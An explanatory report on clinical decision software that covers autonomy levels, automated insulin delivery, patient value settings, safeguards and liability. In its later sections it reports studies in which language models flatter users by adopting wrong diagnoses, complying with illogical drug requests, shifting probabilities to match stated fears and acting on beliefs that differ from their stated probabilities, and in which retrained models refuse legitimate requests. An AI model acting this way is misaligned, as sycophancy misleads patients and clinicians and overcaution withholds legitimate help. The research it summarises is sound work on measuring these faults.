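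Researchers could test for this by adapting Jabbour's design. They would give doctors the case of the man with a 10% risk and tell them he considers a missed cancer only five times as bad as a needless biopsy. The software would use its default ratio of 20 and recommend a biopsy, although by his own values he should wait. One group of doctors would see only the recommendation, a second would also see the ratio, and a third could change the ratio. The researchers would count how many doctors in each group advised him to wait. They would also need cases in which the default suits the patient. Otherwise, a screen that led doctors to override every recommendation would look like a success.

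## Settings for how much a system may do without confirmation

The doctors in those experiments could ignore the software, and nothing would happen to a patient until a person acted. Some newer systems can write a prescription or send it. A system's autonomy level is how much it may do before a human confirms it. This level affects whose values prevail because it determines whether anyone has a chance to notice that a default doesn't suit the patient.

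### One prescription at five levels

Dora is 76 and takes 5 mg of ramipril a day for high blood pressure. Her home readings are still too high. Doubling the dose would lower her risk of a stroke but could make her dizzy when she stands up. Suppose that among 1,000 women like her, the higher dose would prevent 10 strokes over five years and cause 30 bad falls. Dora should then take the higher dose if she thinks a stroke is more than three times as bad as a fall. If she thinks it is five times as bad, the benefit is 10 × 5 = 50 against a harm of 30. If she thinks it is only twice as bad, perhaps because a friend never walked again after breaking a hip, the benefit is 20 and she should stay on 5 mg.

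Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels for clinical software. The article appeared in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in November. Applied to Dora's prescription, the levels look like this:

| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Shows the doctor her readings and current dose |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends 10 mg |
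| A2, human-confirmed execution | Fills in the prescription for 10 mg, which goes to the pharmacy once the doctor approves it |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Sends the prescription itself, within limits such as a maximum dose and a recent normal kidney test |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Follows her readings for months and changes the dose or the plan as they change |

A level applies to one task in one workflow, so a single product can have several levels. The same program might book Dora's next blood test at A3 but only advise on her dose.

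Other organisations number their levels differently. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) includes in level 1 a device that only displays blood pressure trends, which would be A0 here. Hospitals should therefore compare products by what the software does without approval, not by level number.

### Preparing an order and sending it

Liu and Liu emphasize two boundaries. The first is between A1 and A2, where the software starts to prepare orders that a computer can carry out. They require explicit, informed approval of each case before the order goes out.

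The doctor decides either way, but at A1 a doctor who does nothing leaves Dora on 5 mg, and one who agrees has to open the prescription and type the dose, which gives them a moment to remember that she has been unsteady lately. At A2 the new dose is one click away, so automation bias is probably a greater danger, especially if the doctor has 40 such orders to approve before lunch. If the doctor approves them all without reading them, the approval is explicit but hardly informed. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* also warns against adding human oversight as a nominal final check, and recommends placing it before actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences.

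The second boundary, between A2 and A3, is where the software begins to act under a policy someone approved in advance, without anyone approving the particular case. Suppose the software sends Dora's prescription after 24 hours unless the doctor objects. The doctor can still stop it, but silence isn't approval of Dora's case, so this arrangement belongs at A3 however the vendor describes it.

Crossing the second boundary also changes when the patient has to state her values. At A1 or A2, Dora's doctor can ask about falls during the appointment and learn that the default ratio of five is wrong for her. At A3, they need to have that conversation beforehand, and the software needs a record of her answer. Otherwise it will apply the default, and Dora will find out that her prescription has changed when she collects it from the pharmacy.

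Liu and Liu want hospitals to write down what each system may do and under which conditions, much as they define a nurse's scope of practice. They say each permission should rest on evidence from the place where the system runs, and the system should drop to a lower level when its conditions are not met. The proposal is sensible, but nobody has shown that hospitals using it harm fewer patients, or even that two people would assign the same software to the same level. Liu and Liu call for independent studies of both questions.

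They also regard greater autonomy as optional and think A1 or A2 may remain the right level. PHTI disagrees, at least in emphasis. It reports that most products on the market are at its two lowest levels and argues that clinical AI will deliver its full value only if it moves beyond them. That could be true of blood pressure treatment, where patients often wait months for a dose change that takes a doctor two minutes. The argument is less persuasive for decisions where most of the work is talking with the patient.

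### How automated insulin delivery works

Many people with type 1 diabetes already use a system that acts without approval of each step. Their bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin can cause confusion or a seizure within hours, and too little damages the eyes and kidneys over years. An automated insulin delivery system repeats a short loop, typically every five minutes:

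1. A sensor under the skin estimates the glucose level.
2. An algorithm predicts where the level is heading, taking into account insulin that is still active.
3. The algorithm compares the prediction with a target.
4. A pump delivers more insulin, less or none.

Most users still have to tell the system when they eat, because insulin works too slowly to catch up with a large meal.

The target is the input that comes closest to a value input. In a simplified version of the calculation,

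dose = (current glucose − target) / correction factor − insulin still active,

where the correction factor is how far one unit of insulin lowers the person's glucose. Suppose that the reading is 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the correction factor is 50 and 0.4 units are still active. With a target of 110, the dose is 70 / 50 − 0.4 = 1.0 unit. With a target of 150, it is 30 / 50 − 0.4 = 0.2 units. Commercial algorithms are more elaborate, but a higher target has the same general effect.

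A man who lives alone and once woke to find paramedics in his bedroom after a severe low might choose a glucose target of 140 mg/dL. A woman who hopes to become pregnant might choose the lowest target available, because high glucose during pregnancy can harm the baby. Neither should change the correction factor because of these concerns, since it measures how much a unit of insulin lowers their glucose.

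### What users can change

Manufacturers allow very different amounts of choice. These were the ranges in 2025, which a software update can change:

| System | Glucose targets a user could choose, in mg/dL |
|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 | 110 to 150, in steps of 10 |
| MiniMed 780G | 100, 110 or 120 |
| iLet | 110, 120 or 130 |
| CamAPS FX | About 80 to 200 |
| Control-IQ | No free choice, but separate modes for sleep and exercise |

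The rest of the algorithm is mostly locked. Users of commercial systems can't rewrite the prediction model or remove the built-in limits on insulin delivery. On several systems, they can't set the background insulin rate while automation is on. The iLet is the most restrictive and doesn't even let users enter a correction factor.

Locking a control doesn't always stop people from wanting to use it. Some users who want more insulin than their system will give report meals they haven't eaten. The system then acts on false information, which is riskier than an honest request for a lower glucose target.

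Open-source systems are at the other extreme. Patients and their relatives wrote the software, and anyone who installs it can read the code and change almost any setting.

### Trial results

Researchers usually report time in range, the share of the day a person's glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The best test of an open-source system is the CREATE trial, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2022. According to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, the trial followed 97 children and adults for 24 weeks at four sites in New Zealand and compared an open-source algorithm with a pump and sensor that lacked automation. A newer review, *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, describes a 2023 trial by Wadwa and colleagues that tested Control-IQ for 13 weeks in 102 children aged two to five.

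| Time in range | CREATE, open-source system | Wadwa's trial, Control-IQ |
|---|---|---|
| With automation | From 61.2% to 71.2% | From 56.7% to 69.3% |
| Comparison group | From 57.7% to 54.5% | From 54.9% to 55.9% |
| Adjusted difference | 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8) | 12.4 points (9.5 to 15.3) |

Each difference amounts to about three more hours a day with blood sugar in range. Nobody in CREATE had severely low blood sugar or a dangerous build-up of acids from lack of insulin, though a trial of 97 people could easily miss a rare harm.

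Smaller or weaker studies of open-source systems support this. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"*, discuss a randomised crossover trial in which 20 adults achieved results similar to those of commercial systems over four weeks. Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, followed 558 new users of Loop, an open-source system. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months. The study had no comparison group, and participants already had good glucose control when it began, so they were probably more skilled and motivated than most.

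The trials are strong evidence that the loop works. They provide much less evidence on whether choosing the target helps, because Control-IQ, which offers almost no choice, produced nearly the same benefit as the open-source system. Neither trial randomly assigned people to an adjustable or a fixed target. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* describes a British study with a slightly more direct comparison. Thirty users of open-source systems spent 78.5% of their time in range, against 68.2% for 38 users of the MiniMed 670G, an older product with a fixed everyday target. But participants had chosen their own systems, and the algorithms differed in many other ways.

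In one small study, *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, 36 people used the Omnipod 5 for three days at each of three targets (130, 140 and 150) and then chose their own target for five days. Children's time in range was 51.0% on their usual treatment, 61.5% at a target of 130, 64.8% at 140 and 71.2% at 110. The result should not be better at 140 than at 130, which suggests how noisy such short averages are. The children at 110 had also chosen that target themselves, or their parents had, and they may have been doing well already.

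Time in range isn't a neutral measure of success either, because the man who chose 140 to avoid needing paramedics again at night may spend less time in range and still be entirely satisfied.

### Why treatment advice is different

A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day. If the man's target is wrong for him, he will probably know within a week, because he will feel unwell or the alarm will keep waking him. He can then change the target and see the effect.

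Feedback is slower in Dora's case. Her cuff will show within weeks whether the higher dose has lowered her blood pressure, and she will notice any dizziness, but she will never know whether the tablet prevented a stroke. If the man deciding on a prostate biopsy chooses to wait, he may not learn how that turned out for years, and by then he can't make the decision again.

The same pair of researchers offer a way to compare such cases. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, argue that competence isn't enough to let a machine act physically on a patient, and that its authority should also depend on how well people can recover from its failures. They divide recoverability into four parts, which are also useful for drugs and operations:

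| | Extra insulin | A higher dose for Dora | Removing a prostate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone detect the mistake? | Usually within hours | Dizziness within weeks, a needless tablet perhaps never | Often never |
| Can anyone interrupt it? | Yes, by stopping the pump | Yes, by stopping the tablets | Only before or during the operation |
| Can anyone reverse it or make up for it? | Usually, with sugar | Usually, unless she has already fallen | No |
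| Is the harm limited? | Partly, by caps on delivery | Partly, by a maximum dose | No, it can be lifelong |

By this standard, a system could perhaps adjust Dora's dose at A3 with her agreement. Software that schedules operations should stay at A1 or A2 even if its recommendations are excellent.

Fast feedback lets the loop correct a glucose level that is off target, but only the user can correct a target that is wrong for them, and only because they learn from living with the result. A patient who has chosen chemotherapy over comfort care can't try the other option for a week.

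The division of labour does transfer. The patient adjusts one input with a predictable effect but cannot change the evidence or the safety limits. Temporary settings would transfer too. An insulin user can raise the glucose target for an afternoon's cycling without changing the usual one, and Dora might want to postpone any dose increase until after a walking holiday.

### Patients' comfort with AI decisions

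In a Gallup survey from November 2026, over half of American adults said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 36% of primary care clinicians thought their patients were comfortable, about 20 points below the share of adults who said they were. Of the healthcare providers surveyed, 89% had used AI in the past year, but only 20% had received formal training in it.

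*Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) seems to contradict Gallup, reporting that 60% of respondents would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment. The wording probably explains much of the difference. Gallup's question specified that a clinician could overrule the software, while "relied on" suggests that the clinician wouldn't. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, also found that 47% of the 3,488 adults Pew surveyed expected AI to make relations between patients and doctors worse, and 10% expected it to make them better.

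A hospital cannot tell from these findings which level the public would accept, because a clinician "can review and override" a prescription both at A2, before it goes out, and at A3, after Dora has swallowed the first tablet. A better survey would describe and ask about each arrangement separately. Respondents' comfort is also a poor guide to safety, since they had no way of knowing how often the software would be wrong.

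### Who should set the level

In another Pew survey, 53% of US adults felt they had little or no control over the use of AI in their care (Gleeson, 2026, *53% of US adults feel they have no say*). In the same research, 72% considered it very or extremely important that a provider tell them when using AI (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*).

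There is little official guidance on who should choose these settings. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing frameworks don't clearly specify how human oversight should change as systems gain autonomy. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) does distinguish three points where people can intervene: designing the software, using it with a patient, and approving and overseeing it across an organisation.

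The hospital should set the maximum level for each task, because only the hospital can see how the system performs over thousands of patients. Under the American Medical Association's new framework, as Bruce (2026) summarises it in *AMA*, AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. But hospitals also save staff time by raising the level, so they shouldn't be free to raise it for a patient who objects. A clinician should be able to lower the level in unusual cases. Dora should be able to lower it for her own treatment without giving a reason, and a move to A3 should require her agreement.

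The history of open-source insulin delivery is an argument for giving patients more power than this. People with diabetes gave their own pumps more autonomy before any manufacturer or hospital offered it, and trials later supported them. Wilkinson and de Bock point out that these patients already make treatment decisions several times a day, and do better when they don't have to wait for a professional. That is a good reason to let informed patients take risks with their own insulin, but it doesn't extend easily to Dora, who can't see the effects of most of her treatment and didn't write the software.

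Lowering the level can also be dangerous. Someone who switches off automated insulin delivery at bedtime also loses the function that cuts insulin when glucose falls overnight. If Dora asks for a doctor to approve every change and the next appointment is in March, her blood pressure stays high until then. The software should warn her of this, and the hospital should make sure that someone reviews the changes.

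The level of autonomy can differ between patients. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI act alone on cases that meet set criteria and support clinicians with the rest. These criteria would normally cover how certain the software is about the medical facts, but they could also include the patient's values. If Dora confirmed last month that a stroke is ten times as bad as a fall, the software could raise her dose without confirmation, since the advice would change only if that ratio fell to three. If her ratio is 3.5, or if the only ratio on file is the default, the software should send the question to her doctor.

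## Wrong or harmful settings and the safeguards against them

Software might raise Dora's dose because she entered a stroke as ten times as bad as a fall. If she typed 10 but meant 1, the benefit is 10 × 1 = 10 against a harm of 30, and she gets a higher dose than her own values support. A default can be just as wrong, but a doctor has less reason to question a number that the patient appears to have chosen.

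### How a setting goes wrong

Users can misread a scale. Suppose a woman with an irregular heartbeat is considering a blood thinner that, each year, would prevent 20 strokes and cause 10 serious bleeds among 1,000 patients like her. She thinks a stroke is five times as bad as a bleed, so the benefit is 20 × 5 = 100, the harm is 10, and she should take the drug. But the setting is for how many times worse a bleed is than a stroke. She types 5, which makes the harm 10 × 5 = 50 and the benefit 20, so the software recommends against the drug.

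A permitted range wouldn't catch this mistake, because 5 is a sensible answer to either question. The software could repeat her answer as a trade-off: "You would rather have four strokes than one serious bleed. Is that right?" It could also show the advice for a patient with the opposite values, which she would recognise as her own. Both safeguards would add some reading time without reducing her control.

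Settings can also outlast the circumstances in which patients chose them. Suppose a man worn out by chemotherapy gives survival very little weight. Six months later he is in remission and catches pneumonia, and the software suggests comfort care at home because it still uses his old setting. An expiry date on the setting would prompt him to review it. A new diagnosis or hospital admission is a better trigger for review than a fixed number of months, since his priorities could change in a week.

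Expiry dates burden people whose views are settled. A Jehovah's Witness shouldn't have to renew her refusal of blood every year, and if she were unconscious when it lapsed, she might get the transfusion she had refused. An expired entry should therefore prompt a question about whether it still holds, and it should stay visible as her last known wish. The software should never silently revert to its default.

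A simpler version of this fault occurs when a clinic hands a tablet to a patient with the previous patient's slider settings still in place. Resetting the sliders between patients prevents this without reducing anyone's control.

A capacity rating can be too low. Suppose a woman can't speak after a stroke but understands speech, and she shakes her head whenever staff mention a feeding tube. A nurse mistakes her silence for confusion and enters "marginally capable", so the software gives her refusal less weight. (METHAD's early versions undervalued refusals even when the rating was right.) The software should recalculate its advice with the highest rating and, if the advice changes, ask for a second assessment, here with a speech therapist. This safeguard limits the nurse's control, not the patient's, but there may not be time for a second assessment in an emergency.

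Relatives can choose settings in place of the patient. For example, a daughter might interpret for her father, who has lung cancer, and hold the tablet for him. He says he is tired of hospitals, and she moves the slider to "live as long as possible". A log that records only the account used would attribute this choice to him, so it should also record who gave the answer and who interpreted. A private first session with a professional interpreter would be better protection, but patients should be able to decline it because some would hate to be separated from their family.

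Decision support software can present an institution's priorities as the patient's own. For example, a man with a worn-out knee tells the software that he wants to walk without pain, and it recommends physiotherapy "based on your preferences", although his insurer has added a weight on cost. Physiotherapy may well be right for him, but the explanation is false because it leaves out the insurer's setting. The screen should label the cost weight "set by your insurer" and show what the software would recommend without it. This would take some influence away from the insurer without disadvantaging the patient.

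Finally, an extreme value can hide an effective treatment. Suppose a woman with osteoporosis sets "avoid injections" to the maximum because she imagines a needle every morning. The software then hides every injected drug, including one she would need only twice a year. It should ask her to confirm the setting, tell her what it has hidden, and show the flip point, for example "this injection would rank first if you moved the slider from 10 to 7", so that she looks at an option she thought she had ruled out. It should ask only once, because repeated prompts would put pressure on her.

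### When a preference changes the facts

In all of these cases, the medical estimates stay the same. A different fault occurs when a value input changes an estimate.

Suppose Grace has a lump in her thyroid, and a language model estimates a 30% chance of cancer. She considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless operation, so her threshold is 20% and the advice should be to operate. She then types that she is terrified of surgery, and the model lowers its estimate to 15%, which changes the advice to waiting. But her threshold already reflected her fear, and might have been 10% without it. The fear has now been counted twice, the second time as if it were medical evidence. Her doctor could question the ratio of four, but would have no reason to question the 15%.

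Language models can produce false statements to satisfy a user even when they have the knowledge to avoid them. In *When helpfulness backfires* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues gave five models requests that treated a drug's brand name and generic name as two different drugs, such as a request to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is acetaminophen. The models had matched such names almost perfectly in earlier tests, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. Llama 3 8B complied with 47, and the most resistant model, Llama 3 70B, rejected only 21 of the 50.

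The models did much better when the researchers told them they could refuse and prompted them to recall the facts first. GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94% of the requests and correctly explained why, while GPT-4o-mini reached only 62%. After the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on 300 illogical requests, it rejected all 100 requests in a new set about cancer drugs, up from 12 before the training.

That training also made the models refuse some logical requests. The retrained GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20, and a retrained Llama 3 8B with 12. Chen and colleagues regard this as a reasonable balance, since the models explained their refusals. Twenty requests are too few for a precise estimate, but a clinic would struggle with a tool that refused a quarter of legitimate questions. A model trained this way might also reject an unusual but genuine wish.

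### Newer tests of how models respond to pressure

Those models are now old, and newer ones do better but are not immune. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested nine models on 1,391 cases. A simulated patient described the symptoms, received a list of possible diagnoses, and then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding medical information. On average, the wrong diagnosis became the model's leading one in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a plausible alternative. For plausible alternatives, the rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

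One simulated patient, like Grace, rejected the model's diagnosis out of fear of what it would mean and argued for one he found easier to accept. Another claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had always dismissed, and the models adopted that belief 43.0% of the time. The averages were lower for the fearful patient and the two other types who named a diagnosis, ranging from 12.6% to 21.9%.

Counting only the cases where a model adopted the patient's belief understates the problem. The models also changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations where the patient expressed mild doubt without naming a diagnosis. Some of these changes are ordinary instability, because GPT-5.6 Luna in particular also changed its answers when the patient only asked a neutral question. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the results may not apply to products that use them.

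Other studies found related faults:

- **Contradicting test results.** Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave models cases in which the patient's account conflicted with objective findings, such as a man who denied drinking although his liver tests pointed to alcohol. GPT-5 reversed 27.3% of its correct judgements and DeepSeek 5.9%.
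- **Positive or negative wording.** Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models the same trial summaries and asked whether a treatment worked or whether it did not work. The two answers reached the same conclusion 72.0% of the time, against 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive question twice. Over four-turn conversations the gap widened, to 70.7% against 78.4%.
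- **Questions about risk.** In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), models gave in to users on 16.6% of questions about risk factors and how common diseases are, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for other topics. In longer conversations, the odds of giving in were 2.6 times as high when the user was presented as a physician.
- **Irrelevant details.** *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) found that models' estimates of a psychiatric patient's risk of hospitalisation changed with clinically insignificant details and with the wording of the question.

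The result on physicians matters here because doctors often enter the value inputs. If a surgeon types that a patient "really needs this sorted out", the model may be more likely to raise the estimate than if the patient had typed it.

Medical training doesn't reliably make a model less sycophantic. When given plausible alternatives, MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, changed its leading diagnosis less often than the original (48.3% against 79.2%). But in Shen and colleagues' test, a medically trained version of Qwen3 8B reversed half of its correct judgements, while the original reversed 27.3%. Larger models do better, but *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that even GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 were occasionally sycophantic.

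### Whether stated values move probabilities

Most of these patients asserted something false, whereas Grace only said that she was afraid. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of her situation in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They asked six small models for the probability of an event, such as a medical outcome or a student dropping out. In a new conversation, they gave the same evidence, said how bad each kind of error would be, and asked for the probability again along with a decision. The severity of an error is a value judgement, so the probability should have stayed the same. The models often changed it, and also made decisions that contradicted the probability they had just stated.

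This is a practical concern because hospitals that want to keep patient data on their own computers may choose small models. Additional training made the models substantially more consistent, including in subject areas it didn't cover. But the study stated costs as numbers, and a sentence expressing fear could have a larger or smaller effect than a number.

More capable models appear to give steadier estimates when the stated costs change. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models about 500 patients who might need a test for chronic kidney disease. Each model answered 16 prompts per patient, some asking for a probability and others for a decision under stated costs, thresholds or betting odds. For the best models, a single degree of belief per patient was enough to predict the answers to most of the prompts. This would be unlikely if the stated costs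 changed the estimates erratically.

The analysis could still have missed Grace's problem, because its main version fitted a separate decision threshold for each prompt. If mentioning the cost of an operation had lowered every patient's estimated probability by a similar amount, the fitted threshold would have fallen too, and the decisions would have stayed much the same. To detect such a shift, a developer therefore has to compare the probabilities directly.

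### Separate fields for facts and values

A preference can't change an estimate if it never reaches the part of the system that produces the estimate. This is another reason to ask for the probability in a separate question, as Yamin and colleagues did in the triage study, and to apply the patient's threshold outside the model.

If the language model makes the decision itself, the probability on the screen may not be the one its advice is based on. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's decisions helped predict who was ill after accounting for its stated probability. The decisions did help, so the models had used information that their stated probabilities left out, although the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

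Patients rarely separate facts from values, though. The man with the raised prostate blood test might write that his brother nearly died of an infection after the same biopsy. That explains his fear, but it also suggests his brother may have had prostate cancer, which would raise his own risk. If the software treats the whole sentence as a statement of values, it misses the medical information. It should split the sentence, show him both parts and ask whether his brother had cancer.

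Some preferences also legitimately change a prediction about treatment. A woman who hates taking tablets will probably miss some, so a daily tablet may protect her less than it protected people in the trials. Her dislike should lower the predicted benefit of the tablet, but not her predicted risk of disease.

Separate fields therefore give patients less freedom to tell their story in one piece. The loss is small if they can still type freely and correct how the software has sorted their words.

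### Tests a developer can run

Software testers use metamorphic testing when they don't know a program's correct output. They change an input in a way that should have a predictable effect, then check for that effect. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, apply the method to medical predictions, for instance by raising a patient's age and checking that the predicted risk of death does not fall. Developers could test value inputs in the same way.

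Let *p*(*x*, *v*) be the predicted probability of disease for a patient with medical facts *x* and values *v*. If the tester replaces *v* with different values *v*′, the first requirement is

|*p*(*x*, *v*′) − *p*(*x*, *v*)| < *ε*,

where *ε* is a small tolerance. Values must not move the probability.

The second requirement is that the advice must never move against a change in the patient's stated values. If the software recommends a biopsy and the patient then says that a missed cancer is even worse than she first stated, it must still recommend a biopsy. When there are several goals, raising the weight on survival must never replace the recommended treatment with one that has a lower survival score. Threshold rules and weighted sums always meet this requirement unless a programmer has made a mistake, such as reversing a slider, but language models are not guaranteed to meet it.

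A model that ignored the patient would pass both tests, so a third is necessary. The tester chooses cases where the advice should change at a known value setting, tries settings on either side of that point, and checks that the advice changes. Shen and colleagues show why this matters. A compressed version of a Qwen model reversed only 5.3% of its judgements when patients contradicted the findings, but it also extracted so little from complicated histories that this low rate was no evidence of good performance.

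Wu and colleagues tolerate a difference of 0.05 when the output should stay the same. If Grace's threshold were 5%, a fall in the estimate from 7% to 3% would pass that test but reverse her advice. Testers should therefore also count how often the estimate crosses a threshold that patients might plausibly hold.

Language models add random variation, since the same question can produce different answers. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues calculate how large a difference to expect from this alone. They average five estimates made without any stated costs and compare the result with one estimate made afterwards. If the standard deviations of single answers are *σ*₁ before and *σ*₂ after, the expected absolute difference is

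√(2/*π*) × √(*σ*₂² + *σ*₁²/5).

If both are 5 percentage points, this comes to about 4.4 points, so an average difference of 4 points would not be evidence that the costs had any effect. The direction of the changes is also informative, because random variation cancels out over many cases. If fear of surgery consistently lowers the estimate, the average change will be below zero.

The same team propose a test for missing values, in which they replaced one or both costs in the question with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The correct response was to give the probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. Models trained to do this learned to spot missing costs but became worse at making decisions when no cost was missing. The best arrangement for five of the six models was to have one model check whether the question was complete and another make the decision. A clinic could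 use such a check to make the software ask about a patient's values instead of assuming them. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues likewise recommend that a system either ask or apply a clearly stated default that favours safety.

Metamorphic tests can find faults that ordinary accuracy measures miss. In Wu and colleagues' pilot, three heart disease models ranked patients well, with AUCs between 0.85 and 0.90. But when the researchers worsened a sign of heart trouble on the electrocardiogram, the predicted risk fell for 77% to 87% of the 61 test patients.

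The pilot also shows that a test can be wrong. One rule was that changing a patient's sex should not affect the prediction, and the models broke it in 28% to 87% of cases. Sex does affect the risk of heart disease, so the models may have been right to change their predictions. The team plan to have clinicians review their rules before a larger study. Developers should also have clinicians review test sentences about values, to make sure that none contains a medical fact.

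### Which safeguards have evidence

Researchers have tested the behaviour of models far more than the safeguards that patients would see.

| Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Separate fields for facts and values | Tested on models, where asking for the probability separately works; no known trial with patients |
| Permitted ranges | In routine use for insulin targets, but no known trial has compared ranges |
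| Confirmation of extreme settings | No known trial for value inputs |
| Display of the flip point | No known trial |
| Advice under the opposite values | Basu had one model describe it in one case, and its advice followed no more of the patient's statements than before |
| Expiry dates | No known trial |
| Logs of who set what | Some Annalisa tools log changes, but no known trial has measured whether this prevents harm |
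| Checks for missing values | Tested on small models with artificial decisions |

Basu's result doesn't rule out showing patients the advice the model would give under opposite values, because this is meant to help a person notice a mistake, whether or not it improves the model's recommendation.

One inexpensive trial could test several of these safeguards. Researchers would give volunteers a description of a patient's values and ask them to enter those values in different versions of the software, some with a deliberately confusing scale. They would count the wrong entries each safeguard caught and the correct but unusual entries it led people to abandon.

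### The dispute over limits

A competent adult may refuse treatment that would almost certainly help. If a slider stops before the point where the software would recommend no treatment, the developer has decided that no reasonable person would refuse. This is the paternalism that McDougall objected to in Watson, but it is harder to see because the patient appears to be in control. The limit affects people with unusual values, whom a personal setting is supposed to serve.

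The argument for limiting the settings is that software can't tell a deliberate extreme choice from a mistake. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 patients want a biopsy only if their risk is above 50%, and that another 100 enter such a threshold by mistake. Five out of six extreme entries are then errors. Without a limit, the software bases advice on each error and presents a calculation that makes the advice look well reasoned.

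Even so, a cap is a poor remedy for these errors. A woman with a 30% risk who means to enter a 5% threshold but types 95% should have a biopsy. If the software silently reduces her entry to 50%, it still recommends waiting, and nobody learns that she made a mistake. Asking her to confirm the number could catch the mistake and would let the 20 patients with unusual views keep their settings. But people click through messages without reading them, so the software should require her to answer a question, such as whether she would want a biopsy at a 60% risk.

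Much of the dispute is resolved if the software asks about outright refusals separately, as it should when patients weight several goals. The slider's range can then be based on what informed patients choose, and patients can go beyond it after speaking to a clinician. An unusual setting is a reason to check for a mistake, but it should never by itself lower the patient's capacity rating.

Requests for more treatment are different, because a patient's right to refuse an antibiotic doesn't include a right to receive one. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated patients pressed 19 models for unnecessary emergency care. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never agreed in 75 encounters, while GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each agreed in 46.7%. A firm limit on what the software will recommend is justified here, provided the patient can see the limit and ask a doctor for a second opinion.

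Firm limits are also easier to justify when software acts on a setting without confirmation, as with insulin targets, because nobody may notice an error in time. The objection to paternalism applies only to choices patients make for themselves. A patient's right to make unreasonable choices doesn't extend to a hospital that sets the cost weight to its maximum or a relative who enters a refusal on the patient's behalf.

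### Who is liable for a harmful setting

Value settings are too new to have much case law of their own, so courts would have to apply general rules on negligence, consent and defective products. Those rules differ between countries, but they suggest where responsibility would probably fall:

| What happened | Who would probably be responsible |
|---|---|
| The patient understood the options, chose the setting and had a bad outcome | Usually nobody, because an informed choice can turn out badly |
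| The patient misread a confusing scale | The developer, and possibly a clinician who should have noticed |
| A clinician entered the wrong value or capacity rating | The clinician or their employer |
| The software reused an old setting or another patient's | The hospital, and the developer if the design made this likely |
| An institution's value appeared as the patient's | Whoever configured or approved it |

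A patient's setting doesn't by itself relieve her doctor of responsibility. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. If the woman with osteoporosis never hears about the twice-yearly injection because her slider hid it, her doctor may have breached that duty, even though the software did what she asked.

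Developers are also likely to argue that the user chose the setting. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive weakens that defence for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for countries to put it into national law. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of negligence. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. A scale that many patients read backwards could therefore count as a defect, although a court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

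Whoever brings a claim has to show that the setting caused the harm. Investigators could rerun the case with the value the patient intended. If the advice changes, the wrong entry at least contributed, and if it stays the same, the entry made no difference. A related method for language models, from Yamin and colleagues, separates losses due to mistaken probabilities from losses due to the wrong priorities. Either approach needs a log of the probability, the settings, the model version and the advice at the time, because a later version may give different advice.

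Liu and Liu also propose that hospitals prepare an "autonomy safety case", a document that links a system's authority to local evidence and its remaining risks. A hospital that listed a confusing scale there as a known risk and did nothing about it would find it hard to blame the patient.

Fear of liability can distort how the controls are designed and used. A developer worried about lawsuits might narrow every range until patients can hardly change the advice, or require so many confirmations that people give up on the form. A doctor might leave the default in place because changing it creates a record with their name on it. Keeping the default will no longer seem safer if courts also treat accepting it without examining it as a decision.
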